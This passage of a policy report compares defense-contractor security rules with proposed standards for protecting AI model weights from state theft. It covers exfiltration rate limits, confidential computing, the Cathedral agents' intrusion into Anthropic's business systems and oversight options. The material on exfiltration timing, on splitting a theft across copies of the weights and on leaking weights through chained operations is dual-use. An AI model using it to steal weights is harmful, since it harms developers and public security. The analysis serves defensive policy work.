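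The SL5 draft is also more ambitious than Level 3 on vetting. Under the draft, everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for government clearances. People in the top two tiers also go through interviews, and the company rescreens the top tier every 13 months, whereas Level 3 has no scheduled rescreening. Thiergart and colleagues still doubt that private vetting is enough for this attacker and suggest that AI companies may need the government's help.

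### How long would the weights take to leave?

A limit on outgoing data works because model weights are so large. A model with one trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes. An intruder may be able to shrink the file to a quarter of that size by storing each weight less precisely, but this would reduce the model's quality somewhat.

| Outgoing rate | Full weights (2 terabytes) | Shrunken weights (0.5 terabytes) | One drawing (5 megabytes) |
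|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second, an ordinary data center link | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | Less than a hundredth of a second |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 6 days | 5 seconds |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days | 58 days | 50 seconds |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 6.3 years | 1.6 years | 8 minutes |

The limit has to be in hardware, since an intruder who takes over the network could change a software setting. Thiergart and colleagues put it around "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that hold the weights. The enclaves sit inside a larger network with no outside connections. The limit slows a theft even if nobody has noticed it, which no monitoring tool can do.

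The draft doesn't set a rate limit, but the BRICKSTORM intrusions suggest how to choose one. Those intruders went undetected for 393 days on average. For copying out the full weights to take longer than that, the limit would have to be below about 59 kilobytes a second, or below about 15 if the intruder can compress the file to a quarter of its size.

A limit of 59 kilobytes a second is enough to serve about 200 people at once, if each receives 50 words a second at six bytes a word. A public service with a million simultaneous readers would need 300 megabytes a second, and at that rate an attacker could extract the full weights in under two hours. This difference largely explains why RAND's experts had a heated debate about rate limits. Some called them incredibly useful and others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work, and both could be right about different uses.

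The SL5 draft is mainly for a company whose AI models do research internally. Such a company can save capacity by keeping data-hungry systems inside the enclave and sending out only the models' final answers, not their intermediate reasoning. Training one model across several sites is much harder under the draft's limit, because the sites have to exchange huge amounts of data. Data over the limit would travel on encrypted physical media, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make such training infeasible.

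A developer also has to count every copy of the weights when setting a rate limit. If 100 enclaves hold the same weights and each has a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, an intruder who controls them all can take a different hundredth from each and have the whole file in a little over two days. A rate limit also doesn't stop an employee from carrying out a drive, so it depends on the guards, inspections and two-person rules in the rest of the table.

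### Why SP 800-172 has no such limit

Neither the 2021 edition nor the 2025 draft of Revision 3 gives a reason for leaving out such a limit, but the last column of the table suggests one. A rate low enough to protect a drawing would also stop an engineer from sending an ordinary email. NIST wrote the catalogue for all kinds of organisations, and many of them have to send CUI to factories, suppliers and customers. Checking what leaves therefore makes more sense for a contractor than limiting how much leaves. Level 3 provides for such checks by requiring secure transfer solutions between security domains.

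A limit on outbound transfer speed could still help against bulk theft. At 100 kilobytes a second, the 614 gigabytes that hackers took from the Navy's submarine contractor in 2018 would have taken 71 days to transfer. But the hackers could have taken the most important files in the first hour, because individual documents are much smaller than a model's weights.

### Protecting weights while they are in use

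Encryption protects model weights on a disk, but AI chips usually can't run a model on encrypted numbers at a useful speed, so the weights have to be readable somewhere while the model runs. On an ordinary server, the main processor and its operating system control the AI chips. An intruder who takes over the operating system may therefore be able to read the weights from the chips' memory.

Confidential computing closes this route by having the hardware keep part of the machine's memory off limits to the rest of it. In the SL5 draft, the process goes roughly like this:

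1. The accelerator proves its identity with a secret key that its manufacturer built in, and proves that it started with approved software.
2. Only then does the system holding the weights send them, in encrypted form.
3. The accelerator shuts the main processor out of the relevant memory and decrypts the weights.
4. It runs only code with a valid cryptographic signature, and encrypts anything it sends to other accelerators.
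5. It encrypts the results before it lets the main processor read them.

With confidential computing, an intruder with full control of the server would see only encrypted data. Many of RAND's experts independently named it as an important next step, but in 2024 RAND considered it not yet ready for production.

This protection still had gaps in March 2026. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied on a protected area of the main processor for part of it, and chip makers' security claims excluded attacks by someone with physical access. An intruder might also combine permitted operations that are individually harmless but together leak the weights. To prevent this, the chip could accept operations only in an approved order, or engineers could combine many operations into one block and check it as a whole. An AI company can do the latter without the chip maker's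 help, though it may complicate the work. AI companies have to negotiate hardware security features with chip makers years ahead, because they can't add these features to a finished chip.

Level 3 has no comparable requirement. It requires contractors to verify critical software, but an administrator who controls the design server can still read any drawing the server has decrypted. Confidential computing would help the missile company less than an AI developer, because engineers have to view the drawings on their screens.

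### Which level does Level 3 correspond to?

Level 3 lies between SL2 and SL3, closer to SL3. It goes well beyond SL2, which leaves insiders out of its threat model and doesn't call for threat hunting. But it lacks at least five things that RAND expects at SL3: approval of sensitive access by several people, automated anomaly detection, decoys, an insider threat program, and penetration testing by an elite outside team with access to the system's design and code. The missile company could add all five without rebuilding its network. An AI developer with only Level 3 would be further from SL3, because it would also lack an interface that stops people from copying the weights.

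Someone could argue that the requirements reach SL4. NIST wrote them with state attackers in mind, and a contractor may meet the isolation requirement with a stand-alone network, which RAND asks for only at SL5. If the missile company keeps its drawings on such a network and hunts for intruders skilfully, many state groups might fail to get them. Some of RAND's experts thought that even SL3 was enough to stop any attacker.

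This is a fair description of some networks but not of what Level 3 requires. The contractor may choose logical isolation instead, and a certificate doesn't show which it chose. RAND also wants some protections in hardware by SL4, because a state may know of flaws in any software, while Level 3 lets a contractor rely on software for them.

The argument for SL2 is based on the weakest contractor that could win a contract, which would have conditional status and would not yet have isolated its systems or begun hunting for threats. RAND also expects organisations to have every measure of a level, so on a strict reading a Level 3 contractor hasn't reached SL3. It hasn't quite reached SL2 either, because Level 3 doesn't require a program that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws.

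The strict reading goes too far, because RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. An organisation can reach the same goal by slightly different means. But the point about the weakest contractor is sound. A program office that knows only that a company has conditional status should assume SL2. If the company has final status and a stand-alone network, SL3 is a reasonable estimate for documents.

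Adopting the whole SP 800-172 catalogue would bring a contractor to about SL3, and partway to SL4 on supply chain security. An AI developer that did the same would still fall short of SL4, because it would have no limit on outgoing data and little protection for weights in use.

### Two meanings of "state attacker"

NIST and RAND both write about state attackers but mean different ones. NIST's definition of an APT doesn't specify a size or budget, so it covers both a group that breaks into dozens of contractors through one flawed VPN gateway and an agency that spends years on a single target.

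RAND divides operations by the leading states into two classes. OC4 covers standard operations, which these states can carry out more than 100 times a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations they give top priority. UNC5221, the group behind the BRICKSTORM malware, appears to be OC4. On RAND's scale, the spies a Level 3 contractor should expect are therefore about one class stronger than the attackers its required defenses can reliably stop.

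NIST and RAND contradict each other less than they seem to, because they also differ on what counts as success. NIST's strategy allows for some break-ins. If a spy steals 20 drawings from a missile company before the response team cuts off the connection, the requirements have still partly worked. But an AI developer whose weights are stolen has lost the whole model, and catching the thief a day later doesn't undo the loss.

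Cost accounts for most of the remaining difference. Level 3 has to be affordable for more than a thousand companies, and the Department estimates that a small one would spend about $4.3 million on it over three years. The attacker assumed in the SL5 draft could spend over 200 times that amount on one operation. A state has little reason to spend that much to steal one contractor's drawings when cheaper methods work. It might do so to steal an AI model that can do the research to build the next one, which is the case Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for.

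## Could the same kind of certification be applied to AI developers?

Yes, and Congress has told the Defense Department to build something similar. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires a security framework for the AI the Department buys, which must cover theft of model weights. The Department did not appear to have published one by December 2026. A certificate modelled on Level 3 would be a useful check on a developer's offices and suppliers, but simulated attacks run by the government would give much better evidence of whether the weights are secure.

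### What section 1513 requires

CMMC wouldn't normally protect a commercial AI model. It protects CUI, which is government information, and the weights of a model that a company trained for its own customers belong to the company.

Section 1513 of the act, which became law on 18 December 2025, avoids this problem by defining what it covers. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) includes any AI system the Department acquires, along with its source code, weights, training data and details of the methods used to develop it. The framework must address insiders, counterfeit parts, tampering and the "unintended exposure or theft" of AI systems.

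As far as feasible, the Department must draw on NIST's SP 800 series and extend existing programs, including CMMC. It must prioritize the most capable systems. The strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, a legal category that includes classified networks. That is a higher standard than Level 3, which applies to unclassified networks.

The definition leaves a large gap because it covers only what the Department acquires. A developer may not have sold its strongest model, the one a spy would want most, to anyone.

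Another clause may weaken the protection of weights. Where feasible, the Department must design any extra requirements to apply to all its software, though it may add parts specific to highly capable AI. A hardware limit on outgoing data would have to be one of these AI-specific parts, since it makes little sense for ordinary software. The Department must also weigh the security benefits against the downside of slowing AI development.

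The only fixed deadline in section 1513 is for a status report to Congress, due within 180 days. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) gives the due date as 16 June 2026 and notes that neither the framework nor the contract rules have a deadline. That date has passed, as Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets* points out, but it is unclear whether the Department delivered the report. A companion provision, section 1512, set a 31 August deadline for a review of how the Department secures its AI systems, according to Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The report and the review both go to Congress, so the Department could have finished them without the public knowing.

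CMMC is a discouraging precedent. It began with a provision in the act for fiscal year 2020, and its first phase started almost six years later. At that pace, the first contracts with the new AI requirements would appear in late 2031.

### NIST's control overlays

The Department will need a list of requirements, and NIST is working on one that might fit. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) proposes five overlays, each of which selects controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. They cover generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The paper lists model weights among the components to protect.

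The overlay for developers is the most relevant here. According to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), it would link the SP 800-53 controls to two other NIST documents, one on secure development of generative AI and the other a draft guide to misuse risk that includes advice on preventing model theft.

Progress has been slow. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025. In January 2026 it released *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, and invited comments on its structure and first selection of controls. By 20 October 2026, NIST's project page listed no later draft of that overlay and no draft of the one for developers. The main news that day was a name change, made because an executive order had told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

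A finished overlay would be guidance, like SP 800-172, until an agency put it in a contract. The SL5 draft draws on the same catalogue, so the Department could add the draft's stricter controls without inventing a new system.

### What developers already promise

Leading AI developers publish their own safety frameworks, which include commitments to secure model weights. These commitments are hard to compare because each company describes its goal differently.

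Anthropic specifies which attackers its ASL-3 security standard, activated in May 2025, is meant to stop. They are criminal groups, corporate spies, most insiders, and state programs that attack many targets indiscriminately. The standard excludes sophisticated insiders and state programs that target Anthropic specifically. Anthropic said at the time that it used more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to model weights and a limit on outgoing bandwidth. In February 2026 it rewrote the wider policy that ASL-3 came from, separating what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

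Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale. The February 2025 edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends about SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone build weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for one that greatly speeds up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lists controls for models with "High" capability, including regular audits by outside firms. It did not yet have a security standard for the next threshold, "Critical", and OpenAI promised to halt development of a model that reached that threshold until the standard existed.

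Anthropic openly excludes state programs that single out one company and keep trying to breach it. Such a program is close to NIST's definition of an advanced persistent threat (APT). A developer can therefore meet its security commitment and still lose its weights to the kind of attacker the government worries about most.

Outside checks on these promises are limited. Private auditors certify companies against general security standards, which aren't designed to address the theft of weights by a state. Under Anthropic's February 2026 policy, outside reviewers examine some of its risk reports, but reading a report is a much weaker test of security than trying to break in. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights. The law covers the models that section 1513 doesn't, but it doesn't specify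 a level of protection or require an outside security audit.

### The Cathedral intrusion

On 26 October 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's program for outside security researchers. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that four former Department of Government Efficiency staff had founded the company months earlier.

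The agents got in through commercial software that Anthropic uses for administration, sales, personnel and IT. Cathedral says they reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirms that they entered a limited set of systems but says they did not reach source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. The 12 hours may cover only the route that worked. Anthropic also acknowledges that the systems held some business contact details and basic account records. It disabled the software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws.

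Cathedral calls the result a wake-up call, because ordinary office software was enough to endanger a leading AI company. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security, broke some of the program's rules and didn't disclose everything it had done. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a statement in which a spokesperson said Anthropic's monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day.

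Cathedral and Anthropic each have an interest in their own version. Cathedral sells security tools and has contracts with at least three federal agencies, while Anthropic needs customers to trust it. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, read the draft report at the Washington Post's invitation. He thought the problems were significant and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, though he called the risk common, 凤凰网 reports.

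We can learn very little from the case about how secure the weights were. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, and there is no public sign that it tried to reach the weights, so the fact that it didn't reach them isn't evidence that they were safe. Salary records don't give access to the servers that hold the weights either, though they might help a spy decide which employee to bribe.

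Under CMMC's scoping rules, a developer could put its model weights on a separate network and leave its sales software out of the assessment. It could then hold a perfect Level 3 certificate while an intruder read its Slack messages. Section 1513 might require a wider scope, because it covers details of the methods used to develop a model, which engineers may discuss on Slack. But the wider scope would apply only to models the Department had acquired.

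### The case for a government assessor

Section 1513 doesn't specify who should check developers. If the Department followed the approach of CMMC Level 3, DIBCAC or a similar team would check them. This arrangement would have three advantages.

The government's clearest authority is its power to take legal action against contractors that make false claims about their security. The Justice Department reached a steady series of settlements over cybersecurity clauses during 2025, according to Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security*. The law firm expects AI suppliers to face the same legal risk. The government's other powers over developers are weaker. ML Strategies describes a June 2026 executive order that lets developers give agencies early access to their most capable models, but the arrangement is voluntary and covers what the models can do, not how well the company guards them.

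Congress may add to these powers. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The text of a bill in the U.S. Congress lists the theft of model weights as an incident for contractors that supply frontier models to the Department. An assessor would learn from a report of a theft which defenses had failed, although reporting doesn't prevent theft.

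The government also has better intelligence than a private firm about which foreign services are trying to steal models, and how. But the National Security Agency (NSA) and other intelligence agencies hold most of it, so DIBCAC would need their help to use it.

A single team would also apply the same standard to every developer, which would be an improvement on having three companies each describe their security goals in their own terms.

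### The case against

The most obvious objection is DIBCAC's limited capacity, but this is less of a problem than it seems because only a few companies train the most capable models. Suppose there are ten, each with weights in ten data centers, and a team spends two weeks a year at each site. That is 200 weeks of work a year, which would occupy four or five full-time teams. The government could afford that, but DIBCAC would probably have to hire the people.

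The assessors' lack of experience with AI systems is the harder problem. DIBCAC's assessors know laptops, firewalls and factory equipment, and rely on contractors to explain anything unfamiliar. Almost everything in a cluster of tens of thousands of AI chips would be unfamiliar to them, and the developer's engineers would know far more than they do about where a copy of the weights might be.

The rules would also become outdated quickly. Level 3 still uses a list of requirements from 2021. A certificate lasts three years, and a developer may replace its models, chips and data centers in that time.

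Even the top tier planned under section 1513 may be too weak. On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said the head of the NSA had privately told him that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the classified systems in an authorised test, "not in weeks, but in hours", according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. The NSA has issued no statement, so this is a second-hand account without details. If it is roughly right, protection "similar" to that of classified systems would not keep out an attacker with such a model.

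Another objection is specific to the Department, which can have disputes with the developers it buys from. 凤凰网 reports that earlier in 2026 the Pentagon put Anthropic on a list that bars its technology from federal systems, after the company refused to allow the technology to be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. A certification scheme that works through contracts could not cover a developer under a ban like that. A developer in such a dispute might also hesitate to show the Department every weakness in its network.

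Supporters of the procurement route can answer that its influence goes beyond the contracts. ARI, an advocacy group that pushed for the provision, argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that the requirements give suppliers an incentive to protect against model theft, and Crowell & Moring think they may become a standard for the wider market. That is plausible for companies that want defense work, but less so while CMMC's next phase is suspended, because developers have little reason to prepare for an extension of a program that the Department may rewrite.

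### Auditors, embedded evaluators or attackers?

The Department could also leave the checking to others, or use more than one kind of check.

| Who checks | What they can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government assessors | Whether required safeguards exist and work as described | Little experience with AI clusters |
| Private auditors | The same, and whether the company's policies are adequate | The company may choose and pay them |
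| Evaluators embedded in the company | How the safeguards hold up from day to day | They may grow too close to the company, and their access is another way in |
| Government attack teams | Whether skilled attackers can reach the weights | They may miss a route that a better attacker would find |

Private auditors can hire specialists faster than the government can. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a House bill that is not yet law, would rely on private auditors. Under its July text, licensed outside organisations would assess whether a very large developer's safety framework, governance and risk monitoring are adequate. Licensing would give the government some control over who does the assessments. But an auditor could find the policies adequate without learning that an engineer had left a copy of the model's weights on an unprotected server.

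Embedded evaluators would be more likely to hear about that server. The United States has long regulated nuclear power this way, with government inspectors stationed permanently at power plants. An evaluator who works at the company every day can see a temporary exception become permanent, which an assessor who visits every three years can't.

Embedding outside evaluators gives a spy more people to target. In April 2026, a group of unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, then an unreleased Anthropic model. They reportedly used the credentials of someone at an outside firm that evaluates Anthropic's models, together with details from a data breach at another company (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic had no indication that the activity went beyond the evaluation firm's systems, and using a model is not the same as stealing its weights. Still, embedded evaluators should have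 as little direct access to weights as possible and go through the same vetting as the developer's staff.

Attack tests come closest to showing whether a developer could withstand a state attacker. A government team could copy the methods of intelligence services, which a private team may not know. The Department already has such teams, and section 1507 of the same authorization act limits cuts to them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Using them to test a private company would require the company's agreement or a new law.

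A developer could make the test safe by storing a dummy file of random numbers, as large as the real weights and protected in the same way. The team would try to get the file out, and the defenders, who would not have been warned about the test, would try to detect the attempt. If outgoing data were limited to 100 kilobytes a second, a team that reached the file on the first day of a 30-day test could remove about 259 gigabytes, or 13% of a two-terabyte model. The result would show whether the limit held and how much data left before anybody reacted. Cathedral's test measured neither, because it was about business software and the two sides disagreed afterwards about its rules.

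For the few developers whose weights a state would most want, the best arrangement is probably to run attack tests at least once a year and have a few vetted evaluators inside the company check that it fixes the weaknesses the testers find. A Level 3 style assessment could still cover the office network and the suppliers, because Cathedral got in there and the 24 requirements were written for roughly that kind of network.
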